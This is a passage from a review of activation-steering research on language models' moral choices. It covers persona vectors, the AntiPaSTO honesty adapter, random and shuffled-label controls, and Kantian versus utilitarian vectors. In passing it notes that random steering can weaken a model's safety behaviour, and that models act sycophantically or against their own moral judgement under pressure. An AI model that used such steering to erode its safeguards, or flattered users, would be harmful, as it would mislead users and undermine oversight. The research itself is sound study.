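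They added the vector to every token at one layer, then rescaled the activation to its original length so that only its direction changed. On 32 held-out dilemmas, each unit of α raised the probability of breaking the rule by 2.2 percentage points for the consequentialist vector, 2.6 for the emotional one and 1.7 for the relational one. They varied α from −5 to 5, so the total change was roughly 17 to 26 points.

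The researchers compared steering with system prompts that told the model to emphasise or ignore each kind of context. For example, one prompt told it to treat everyone as having equal standing, whatever their family ties. At α = 5, the vectors increased rule-breaking more than the prompts did for all three kinds of context. At α = −5, the vectors reduced it more than the prompts did for emotional and relational context, but less for consequentialist context. The researchers tested only one prompt for each condition, so better-written prompts might have done as well as the vectors.

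Positive and negative values of α had opposite effects, and the choices moved steadily between them. General damage to the model would more probably have pushed its answers towards 50% in both cases. However, the experiment did not test a random direction, so it cannot show how much of the movement depends on this particular vector. The comparison with system prompts cannot show this either.

### Sensitivity to context or willingness to break rules?

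Sauter and Schirmer describe their result as control over the model's sensitivity to context, but one of their checks suggests a simpler description, that the vectors shift the model's choices directly. When they added the same vectors to the original dilemmas, which had no extra context, the choices moved just as much, by 2.5 points per unit of α for the consequentialist vector, 2.8 for the emotional one and 2.0 for the relational one.

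If steering had made the model more sensitive to context, the gap between the dilemmas with and without context should have widened as α rose. The table shows that gap, calculated from Sauter and Schirmer's fitted lines for the consequentialist vector. All figures are in percentage points relative to the unsteered original dilemma.

| α | With added context | Without added context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
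| −5 | −2.1 | −13.1 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 8.9 | −0.6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 11.9 | 8.0 |

(The middle value without context should be exactly zero, but the fitted line misses it slightly.) The gap does not widen and may shrink a little. The same holds for the other two vectors. Steering seems to have changed how willing the model was to break rules in general, while the added context made about the same difference as before. This is plausible because, when building the vectors, the researchers gave the most weight to dilemmas in which the probability of breaking the rule had risen most.

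According to the same fitted lines, an α of about 4 moves an original dilemma as far as the consequentialist context does. The vector comes from the difference between reading a fact and not reading it, so the steered model may behave as if the prompt had mentioned additional lives at stake. The shift could therefore come from a change in how the model understands the situation, and it doesn't show that the model values consequences more. A first check would be to ask the steered model how many people are in danger.

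The researchers also tested whether steering had harmed the model's other abilities. Accuracy on general knowledge, everyday language reasoning and the moral benchmark ETHICS fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points, but the losses on some parts of ETHICS were larger. With the emotional vector at α = 5, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 61.2% on the utilitarianism part and from 86.8% to 78.3% on the virtue part. On two of the five parts, the model scored 49.7% and 50.1% at every value of α, so these parts could not show any damage. Without them, the average loss was 5.4 points instead of 3.3.

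### Training for honesty and testing on dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer derived their vectors from dilemmas much like the ones they tested. Clark set a harder test by training only on simple statements about being honest or dishonest, then evaluating on 1,360 moral dilemmas from a separate benchmark, DailyDilemmas. In one, a project manager at a marketing firm notices a colleague using company resources for a private project and must decide whether to report it.

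The training data consist of 800 pairs of short texts that differ only in whether they begin with "You are honest" or "You are dishonest". The model processes each text without generating an answer. At the last token, about 95% of the activation is the same for both texts in a pair, and the method uses the remaining difference as a reference direction.

The persona-vector recipe would now add this direction to the activations. AntiPaSTO trains an adapter instead, a small set of additional parameters that changes how the model's layers process their input. It splits each selected weight matrix W into three factors, U, S and V, plus a remainder, and learns how to change them:

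W′(α) = U (S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + remainder

Here ΔS strengthens or weakens patterns that the layer already uses, and R(α) rotates the inputs those patterns respond to. Switching α from +1 to −1 reverses both the rotation and the change in strength. Training rewards the adapter when the two settings move the activations in opposite directions along the reference direction, and penalises it when the model's next-token probabilities change too much. AntiPaSTO changes the weights rather than adding a vector, so it is not steering in the strict sense, but it still bears on whether a contrast between two characters can carry over to moral choices.

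Clark instructed the models to answer immediately with yes or no and calculated the log-odds of "yes". To find out whether the adapter affected unrelated answers, Clark added 40 control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour. The score, called Steering F1, combines three rates:

net correct = max(0, correct flips − wrong flips)

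precision = net correct / (net correct + flips on control questions)

recall = net correct / target questions

Steering F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that flips 20% of the honesty questions in the right direction and 25% in the wrong direction scores zero. Clark also gives flips more weight if the unsteered model was confident in its answer, and applies a further penalty based on the probabilities at the two settings.

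### Checking the comparison with prompting

On Gemma-3-1B, the main test model, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2 and simple prompts such as "You are honest" scored 4.5, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 6.9-fold improvement. The advantage looks smaller in the flip rates used to calculate the scores. The last column of the table applies the formula to these rates without the confidence weights or the additional penalty.

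| Method | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Control flips | Published score | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 31.2 | about 32 |
| Simple prompts | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 4.5 | about 14 |

Without the weights, AntiPaSTO's score is a little over twice that of prompting. The weights are somewhat justified, since they show that prompting mostly changed answers the model had been nearly undecided about, while AntiPaSTO also changed confident ones. But AntiPaSTO was no more selective, with a precision of about 37% compared with 39% for prompting, so it scored higher by changing more answers of every kind.

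Simple prompts are also a weak baseline. Prompting scored 13.0 when GPT-4o-mini wrote more elaborate prompts. AntiPaSTO beat these prompts on five of the six values Clark tested and lost on courage. Some of the wins are uncertain. The score for friendliness, for example, was 12.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1 over three training runs. Prompting also won on Llama-3.1-8B, by 19.9 to 9.4, even though the AntiPaSTO figure is the best of several exploratory runs. On Gemma-3-12B, AntiPaSTO's best run scored 43.9 against 17.2 for prompting, but it also flipped the answers to 67.9% of the control questions.

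The control questions are the main reason to doubt that the adapter targets honesty. On Gemma-3-1B, the adapter flipped a larger share of the control questions than of the honesty questions. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, going from α = −1 to α = +1 moved the log-odds by 0.8 towards the honest answer, 1.0 towards the correct arithmetic answer and 1.6 towards the proposed option in the preference questions. The arithmetic result could still be a consequence of honesty, because a dishonest character may give wrong answers on purpose, but a change in favourite colour is harder to explain this way. A general pull towards "yes" would move the preference answers and would also be scored as honesty in every dilemma where honesty favours the proposed action. Also asking about the opposite action would distinguish this pull from honesty.

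Clark's worked example is also weak evidence of control. OLMo-3-7B-Think is asked whether to tell a white lie to avoid losing a job. Its score was 0.625 without steering and rose in both directions, to 1.125 at α = −1 and 1.000 at α = +1, although Clark describes the scores as changing smoothly in one direction. The model answered "yes" each time and gave nearly the same explanation.

Clark also tested an added vector as a baseline, and it scored zero on Gemma-3-1B. It flipped no answers, even on the control questions, so it may have been too weak. On Qwen3-4B the same kind of baseline scored 6.1, higher than simple prompting (2.6) but lower than AntiPaSTO (9.3). These results therefore do not show that added vectors cannot change moral choices.

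Clark did not run a random adapter of the same strength, which would have measured the effect of an arbitrary disturbance. Two tests replaced parts of the method with random choices, and the score fell from 21.4 to 1.8 in one and 8.3 in the other. But both tests still optimised the adapter for honesty, so they show only that the replaced parts matter. AntiPaSTO shows that training on a two-word contrast can change decisions in unfamiliar dilemmas, at least in small models. It gives much weaker evidence that the model now values honesty more, because nearly half of the control answers changed too.

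### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the three studies provide little evidence about steering them. Sun and Zhang asked for a decision with a brief justification, and Sauter and Schirmer switched off reasoning in their main experiments. Clark's OLMo-3-7B-Think is a reasoning model, but it had to answer the benchmark questions immediately. Huang, Kwak and An steered models during four-step moral reasoning, but they used a vector for keeping to one ethical theory and measured accuracy on benchmark questions.

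Without steering, reasoning made little difference to the effect of context. When Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the average shifts changed by no more than 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's response to consequentialist context fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

Reasoning can matter more when a model acts against its own moral judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that versions of Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 did this under pressure. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards their judgement, more than an unrelated task of the same length did. In OLMo-3, simply naming the relevant moral norm accounted for about a third of the effect. Only 8% of that model's reasoning texts finished within the 512-token limit, so most of its decisions followed incomplete reasoning. Reasoning might also undo some of the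 effect of steering, but the experiment did not test this.

A vector that remains active during the reasoning could equally change the argument itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to use an external tool. A simple probe could predict the decision before the visible reasoning began. Steering along a direction taken from that early point changed some decisions and affected the reasoning that followed. If moral choices work the same way, a steered model's long justification may partly result from a decision the vector had already influenced.

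Steering can also cut the reasoning short. In one example from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), adding a vector for an "arbiter" persona in the fourth paragraph of its reasoning made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B commit to a solution and stop. In a moral dilemma, a model that stops early might choose differently because it never reached a later consideration, so researchers would need to report both the choice and the length of the reasoning. Reasoning can also counteract steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* traced refusals that survived steering to the model's chain of thought.

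*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) has the design closest to the missing test. It steered Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B towards emotions such as fear and sadness while they made choices about gambles, and compared steering everything the model wrote with steering only its reasoning, not its final answer. Steering only the reasoning in the gang-leader dilemma would show whether a persona vector can change the decision through the considerations the model writes down, without acting directly on the tokens that state its choice.

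## Would any push of the same size have moved the choices?

Sun and Zhang, Sauter and Schirmer, and Clark did not test random pushes of the same size. This matters because a strong push in any direction may change an answer the model was nearly undecided about. Researchers have also found that random pushes can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

A random-direction control repeats the experiment with the same layer, dilemmas and scoring, but replaces the mercenary vector with a random vector of the same length. If the mercenary vector makes a model more willing to kill the gang leader and random vectors do not, the effect depends on the direction of the push. If random vectors have nearly the same effect, the mercenary content explains little of it.

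### How close a random direction comes to the tested one

Researchers usually make a random direction by drawing each of its numbers independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector to the desired length. Every direction is then equally likely, and such a vector is called isotropic.

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To find its typical size for a random direction, rotate the axes so that the persona direction becomes the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the typical cosine is therefore

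√(1/d) = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

A random vector of length 10 typically has a component of 0.16 along the persona direction, and this component is as likely to point backwards as forwards. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosines between 320 random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B and found a standard deviation of 0.0141, the value expected in about 5,000 dimensions. An isotropic control therefore compares the persona vector with directions nearly orthogonal to it.

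### Why an isotropic vector can be too easy a comparison

A model's activations vary more in some directions than in others. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts and found noticeable variation in only 57 to 63 of its 4,096 dimensions, depending on the layer. The true number may be higher, because 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 dimensions of variation.

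If 60 dimensions held nearly all the variation in the model's activations, an isotropic random vector would have on average only 1.5% of its squared length in them. A persona vector is a difference between real activations, so most of its length would lie in those dimensions. Later layers may respond less to a push along directions in which their input rarely varies, so an isotropic vector could have little effect for that reason alone.

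Luo and colleagues therefore also drew random directions from the eight dimensions in which Qwen3-14B's activations varied most. Their steering vector, meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), moved the logit difference between the two possible answers by 4.23 in the intended direction. The 95th percentile of this shift was 2.35 for the isotropic vectors and 3.84 for vectors from the eight dimensions. The latter were much harder to outperform, partly because they resembled the steering vector more. The typical cosine between random directions in eight dimensions is 1/√8, or about 0.35, and the measured cosine with the steering vector was 0.34.

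### Stricter controls

A random vector of the same length is the minimum control, and it leaves some simple explanations open. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared contrastive steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. With the original answer labels, the steering vectors had an average advantage of 4.94 standardised units, and the advantage was similar against each random vector. With the labels reversed, the average advantage was about zero. This may be because the steering vectors carried both the meaning of an answer and the label it had when the researchers built them. These two effects would push the same way in the original format and cancel in the reversed one.

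**Shuffled labels.** A stricter control uses the same texts as the real vector. For each pair of texts, the researcher decides by coin toss which one counts as showing the trait, and then averages the differences as usual:

v_shuffled = (1/n) · Σ εᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, n is the number of pairs, and each εᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. After rescaling, the shuffled vector has the same length as the real one. It comes from text with the same subject matter and vocabulary, but the trait no longer has a consistent sign.

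This control can be too hard to pass. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, each shuffled average would point either along the real vector or directly against it. Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, with a quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors having a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, but those four were nearly copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Adding more pairs does not help much, because it mainly shortens the shuffled average, and the rescaling restores its length. A vector that fails to outperform its shuffled versions may therefore still have a specific effect, so a study should report the cosines alongside the result.

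**Equal disturbance of unrelated outputs.** Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. To correct for this, researchers measure how much each vector changes the model's output on prompts that have nothing to do with the tested behaviour:

off-target KL = average over unrelated prompts x of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_steered(· | x) )

In this formula, p is the model's distribution over the next token without steering and p_steered is the distribution with it. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. If two tokens are equally likely and steering makes them 71% and 29% likely, the divergence is about 0.1, the level Luo and colleagues chose. They adjusted the strength of each vector until the divergence reached that level on neutral prompts, then looked at the vector's effect on sycophancy.

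For small pushes, the off-target KL is roughly ½c²·vᵀFv, where c is the strength of the push, v is its direction, and the matrix F describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. Vectors of the same length can therefore change the outputs by different amounts. If a random vector points in a less sensitive direction than the persona vector, it has to be longer for a fair comparison. The result also depends on which prompts count as unrelated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the same quantity, measured on 50 unrelated prompts, to represent the side effects of steering, and divides the gain in the target's probability by it.

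Luo and colleagues tested 320 isotropic vectors matched to the real vector in how much they disturbed the model, and none had as large an effect. But their mean effect was still 1.12 in the intended direction, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Without this control, researchers would have attributed that share to the anti-sycophancy content. The rest is harder to attribute to general disturbance, because reversing the real vector moved the score by 3.90 in the opposite direction.

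**Irrelevant contrasts.** The random vectors don't come from a model that has just received an instruction. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* points out that subtracting their effect therefore doesn't remove effects that any instruction would have caused. Researchers can address this by using the same method to build a vector from an irrelevant contrast. For the mercenary vector, they might contrast a character who grew up by the sea with one who grew up inland. The resulting vector would reflect the effect of following a character description, with little moral content. A vector built for a rival moral view would be an even closer comparison.

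Whether other pushes of the same size also work can depend on the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Llama model to translate English into Spanish and a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. They then tried other structured directions of the same length. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several of the others. The vectors were 26 times larger in Llama and 77 times larger in Qwen than the change the task itself normally causes at the steered layer, and vectors of the natural size had little effect.

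### The largest comparison so far

Raj ran three of these controls on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and accepting correction, but no moral dilemmas. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer and a steering strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. This produced 109 distinct combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. On average, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144).

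Raj compared each of the 109 combinations with 20 vectors of each control type. For the matched-disturbance control, the off-target prompts came from the six other behaviours. The table pools the results for the four models.

| Control | Mean effect of control vectors | Combinations above the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |
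| Equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84.4% |

The means are weak evidence that random pushes do nothing, because they would be near zero even if many individual random vectors had large effects. A shuffled vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so large effects in opposite directions cancel. Raj also steered each behaviour both up and down. If every push made a model more sycophantic, this would count as a success when the aim was to increase sycophancy and as a failure when the aim was to reduce it, and the two would cancel in the average. This could explain why Raj's random vectors averaged about zero while those of Luo and colleagues did not.

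The last column is more informative because it accounts for the spread of the control vectors' effects. With only 20 control vectors, the 97.5th percentile lies between the largest and second-largest effects. A vector no better than its controls would exceed it between 1/21 and 2/21 of the time, so we would expect about 5 to 10 of the 109 combinations to do so by chance. Even when the controls were made from shuffled labels, 79 did. Most of the effects therefore depended on the direction of the vector. The exceptions are concentrated in Llama 3.1 8B, where only 53% of combinations exceeded the threshold for shuffled labels. Some of these failures may have occurred because the shuffled vectors still resembled the real one, as Luo and colleagues' cosines show.

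Raj's design gives the real vectors one advantage. Raj chose each layer and strength because the real vector worked well there, and never chose layers separately for the random vectors. Testing on new questions removes the effect of luck in that choice but doesn't remove the advantage.

### How unusual is the persona vector?

The following numbers are invented. A mercenary vector raises the share of answers in which the model kills the gang leader from 20% to 32%, a gain of 12 percentage points. Fifty random vectors of the same length raise it by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The excess is

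12 − 8 = 4 points, or 4/3 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations

An average random push would have produced two-thirds of the apparent mercenary effect. Exceeding that average by 4 points is not very unusual either. If the effects of random vectors follow a normal distribution, about 9% of them reach 12 points or more, so four or five of the 50 random vectors would probably have had at least as large an effect as the mercenary vector.

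To find out whether the mercenary vector is special, we have to compare it with individual random vectors, using their standard deviation of 3 points. It is easy to use the standard error of their mean by mistake, which makes the result look much stronger. That standard error is 3/√50, or 0.42 points, and the 4-point difference is more than nine times as large. But this means only that the average random vector has an effect below 12 points.

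Counting avoids the assumption of a normal distribution. Luo and colleagues calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the tested vector were just another random one, as

p = (1 + number of random vectors with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random vectors. If four of the 50 matched the mercenary vector, p would be 5/51, or about 0.10.

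The formula cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). This is the probability that the tested vector would rank first by chance if it were just another random draw, because it would then be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking.

| Random vectors | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| 10 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| 99 | 1/100 = 0.01 |

With ten random vectors, this method cannot give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. Testing more dilemmas does not help, because the smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of random vectors. Fitting a normal curve to the random vectors' effects can give a smaller p-value, but that value depends on the assumed shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

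Testing several controls at once requires still more vectors. Luo and colleagues wanted to pass three controls at a threshold of 0.01, using a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by three. They used 320 vectors per control because with 100, the smallest possible corrected value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, and they could not have passed whatever the results. Raj treats the comparisons with 20 vectors as descriptive rather than as significance tests.

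### Effects that differ from prompt to prompt

Steering can have a larger average effect than random vectors and still move many individual answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would move about half the answers the wrong way if it didn't shift answers in one direction overall, so for behaviours near 50%, steering was no more reliable than an unrelated vector.

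Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions and when the activations with and without the trait formed clearly separate groups. Braun found that both properties also predicted success in a longer study. Researchers can check both before steering. If the differences used to build a mercenary vector point in many different directions, their average may not correspond to anything consistent in the model.

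Luo and colleagues tested their vector on its worst questions as well as on average. They ranked its effects on 128 questions and took the seventh-smallest, which marks roughly the worst 5%. On that question, steering moved the logit difference 1.5 units the wrong way, which was no better than the result for any of the random controls. They do not know how large an improvement this test could have detected, so the result does not show that the vector is as erratic as a random one.

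Raj found a different kind of inconsistency when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. A judge model rated hallucination (invented or unsupported claims) from 0 to 4. The average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with it, whether the vector pushed towards hallucination or away from it. A general disturbance would produce this pattern. Sycophancy, by contrast, still rose and fell with the direction of steering. A study of moral dilemmas could report how often choices move in the intended direction under the persona vector and under the random ones, then repeat the test with the persona vector reversed.

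### Many vectors can produce the same behaviour

Even if a persona vector passes all these controls, behaviour alone cannot establish that it is the model's representation of the persona. Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors non-identifiable, meaning that one cannot tell from the model's outputs which vector produced them.

Their argument begins with an approximation. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how much each logit changes when each activation changes. If there is another vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

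J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so adding v₀ to the steering vector leaves the output the same. Any multiple of v₀ would also do, which gives infinitely many different vectors with the same effect. The proof holds only where the approximation does. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the gang-leader dilemma may have one elsewhere.

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B along five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and found that the trait scores hardly changed. But the added vectors had a length of 1, which may be small compared with a raw activation difference. In another test, added vectors as long as the steering vector changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The experiments therefore support the claim that clearly different vectors can receive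 similar scores for a trait, but not the stronger claim that they produce the same outputs.

The same study compared vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the vectors produced similar trait scores. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect.

Other studies support this. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real vector produced 73% of its effect on average.

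Shih and colleagues show that different internal changes can also produce similar answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep track of a state that changed with each move in a sequence. When they edited the model's internal record of the current state, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases. An ordinary steering vector produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, but the change it made had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 with that edit, a difference the text of the answers would not have revealed.

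Passing a random control therefore shows that the direction matters, but we need separate evidence that it represents the trait it is named after. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to make Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users, scoring each model in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four cases. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of them. In those three cases, the vector may have made the model oppose the user rather than follow the facts more closely, and a test with only mistaken users could not have distinguished the two. A moral test has the same weakness if the rule-breaking option is always the violent one, because a vector that only makes the model favour violence would look like one that makes it give less weight to rules.

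## Does a vector built for a moral view carry that view?

Suppose a researcher wants a model to approach the gang-leader dilemma as a Kantian deontologist, who judges an act by the rule it follows. The researcher builds a vector by contrasting an instruction to apply Kantian deontology with a neutral one. The first instruction differs from the neutral one both in calling for an ethical theory and in specifying which theory to use. The vector may therefore only make the model argue more like a moral philosopher in general, and a comparison with random vectors would not reveal this.

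In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun tested whether a vector built for one moral view carries that view. Their competing-target test compares it with a vector built the same way for a rival view. If a Kantian vector carries Kant's theory, it should make answers more Kantian than a utilitarian vector does.

### The competing-target test

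Xu and Sun tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on dilemmas from MoralChoice and the expert-written benchmark MoReBench. A neutral instruction asked for a decision and a short explanation. A "named" instruction asked for the same under a particular moral framework, and a "defined" instruction also explained the framework. On 64 dilemmas, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt at layer 20 of 32, and subtracted the activation under the neutral instruction from the activation under the defined one. Three methods of turning these differences into vectors gave almost the same direction. They then steered the models on eight dilemmas that they had not used to build or tune the vectors.

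A judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer separately for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. For each framework, it gave up to two points each for using the framework's standard, applying that standard to the situation, and drawing the conclusion from it, but no points for merely naming the framework. Dividing the total by six gave a score between 0 and 1.

Two quantities summarise the scores. Selectivity measures how far an instruction or vector q moves an answer towards its target t rather than towards the rival r:

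Sel(q) = Δ_t(q) − Δ_r(q)

Here Δ is the change in a score compared with the unsteered answer. Specificity compares the two vectors on the same score Y:

Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_r)

In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either raise the matter under the school's policy or falsify evidence against the student. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When the instruction named Kantian deontology, the Kantian score rose by 0.17 to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell by 0.83 to 0.00, so the instruction's selectivity, the difference between the two changes, was 1.00. Steering with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector left both scores at 0.83, so selectivity and specificity were both zero.

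Xu and Sun averaged the specificity of the two vectors because one vector may be stronger than the other. For example, if neither had any specific content, the Kantian vector might still raise both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian vector raise both by 0.1. Their specificities would then be 0.1 and −0.1, which correctly average to zero. Some bias remains if the vectors differ in strength and general ethical language also affects one score more than the other.

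### Showing that two vectors are equivalent

A small measured difference is weak evidence that two vectors do the same thing, because a study with few dilemmas can easily miss a real difference. A non-significant result on an ordinary significance test doesn't show that there is no difference. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the vectors differ by enough to matter. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger.

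Xu and Sun set this margin at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the judge's six-point scale. They resampled the dilemmas 10,000 times to find a one-sided 95% upper bound on the average specificity. They classed the vectors as below the margin if this bound was below it and a second test, which used all 256 ways of changing the signs of the eight dilemmas' results, gave the same result. They classed vectors as framework-specific if the average reached the margin and was reliably above zero, and everything else as undetermined.

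Prompting was the positive control. If the named and defined instructions had also failed to separate the frameworks, it would probably have meant that the judge could not tell them apart or that the models could not apply them. The instructions separated the frameworks clearly in all three models, but the vectors did not in any of the 18 combinations of model, extraction method and strength in the main experiment. The table shows the results for the standard persona-vector recipe at the higher strength, after Xu and Sun added 24 dilemmas to the original eight.

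| Model | Selectivity of the named instruction | Average specificity of the vectors | Upper bound (margin 0.083) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Word-for-word matches between answers provide evidence that does not depend on a judge. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical answers in about a fifth of the pairs in Llama and OLMo. Nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the model's answer in exactly the same way. In Qwen, 59% of the pairs were identical, but most of them matched the unsteered answer, which suggests that the steering was too weak to have much effect.

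The higher strength was still a dose of only 0.20 in Llama, 0.11 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen, and the added vectors were a sixth to a half as long as the average activation difference between the two instructions. When Xu and Sun used vectors as long as that difference, average specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03, but the upper bound fell below the margin only in Llama, and the other two results were undetermined. The evidence for equivalence is strongest for gentle steering. With stronger steering, the vectors still separated the frameworks far less than prompting did, but eight dilemmas were too few to rule out a small useful difference.

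A few configurations did reach the margin. In OLMo, vectors built from the named instructions reached 0.12 at their natural length, and the standard pair reached 0.14 at twice that length, but there answer quality fell too far. In both cases, the utilitarian vector lowered OLMo's utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it further. In Llama, steering at layer 26 reached the margin, at 0.09, but steering at the layers around it did not.

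The experiment also shows that the usual checks can mislead. On the dilemmas used for tuning, three configurations raised their target's score by about 0.1, outperformed random vectors and kept the answers coherent, but all three lowered that score on the new dilemmas.

### What the two vectors have in common

Geometry helps to explain this result. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

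s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

so that

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If both vectors have length r and the cosine between them is c, the length of d follows from expanding the square:

‖d‖² = ‖v_K − v_U‖²/4 = (2r² − 2r²c)/4 = r²(1 − c)/2

Dividing by r² and taking the square root gives the length of the specific part relative to the whole vector:

ρ = ‖d‖/r = √((1 − c)/2)

With a cosine of 0.875, ρ is √0.0625 = 0.25, so a Kantian vector of length 4 would have a specific part of length 1. The shared part would be about 3.9 long, because the two parts are at right angles and their squared lengths sum to 16. Xu and Sun measured cosines of 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, which give values of ρ between 0.22 and 0.28. The specific part accounted for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length.

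For small pushes, ρ also predicts how selective the vectors will be. Let g be the direction in which the answer becomes Kantian rather than utilitarian fastest. A push of length α along each vector then has the following selectivity towards its own target:

Kantian vector: α(g·s + g·d)/r

utilitarian vector: −α(g·s − g·d)/r

Averaging the two cancels the shared part and leaves α(g·d)/r. This is ρ times the selectivity of a push of the same length along d alone. Since ρ is about a quarter, about three-quarters of that selectivity is lost.

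The part shared by the Kantian and utilitarian vectors resembled the activation change caused by a generic instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It was less similar to the change caused by a paragraph of non-moral filler. Vectors for three other theories, including virtue ethics, overlapped heavily with the first two. But the shared part isn't purely ethical, because it had a cosine of about 0.7 with the part shared by Xu and Sun's vectors for an economic and a legal perspective. It therefore seems to represent an instruction to approach the question through some explicit framework.

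### Steering along the difference

Discarding the shared part and steering along d at its natural length recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. Random vectors as long as the framework vectors recovered about as much, because they lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian score unchanged, which counts as movement towards Kant under the selectivity formula. Researchers who tested only a Kantian vector could therefore mistake a general disturbance for Kantian content. Comparing the Kantian and utilitarian vectors cancels this effect.

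Stronger pushes along d recovered more of prompting's selectivity. Pushes of up to four times d's natural length recovered between a quarter and four-tenths of it without damaging the answers too much, while random pushes of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, pushes along d recovered almost half in Llama and Qwen, but the answers fell below the quality limits. OLMo's answers ran on until they reached the length limit.

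More precise vectors did not make steering as selective as prompting. The researchers calculated the exact difference between the activations under the two defined instructions for each test dilemma, which removes any error from averaging over other dilemmas. This recovered no more than the averaged vector did. They then replaced the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer with the one it would have had under a defined instruction. The model's next-token probabilities matched those under the instruction, but the full answer recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity. A prompted model can attend to the instruction's tokens as it generates each word, but changing a single position does not supply those tokens.

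The shared part alone also moved answers towards Kantian reasoning in all three models, although the effect was clearly larger than that of a random push only in OLMo. A utilitarian vector contains the same shared part, so steering with that vector can make an answer less utilitarian.

### Why tone vectors pass the test

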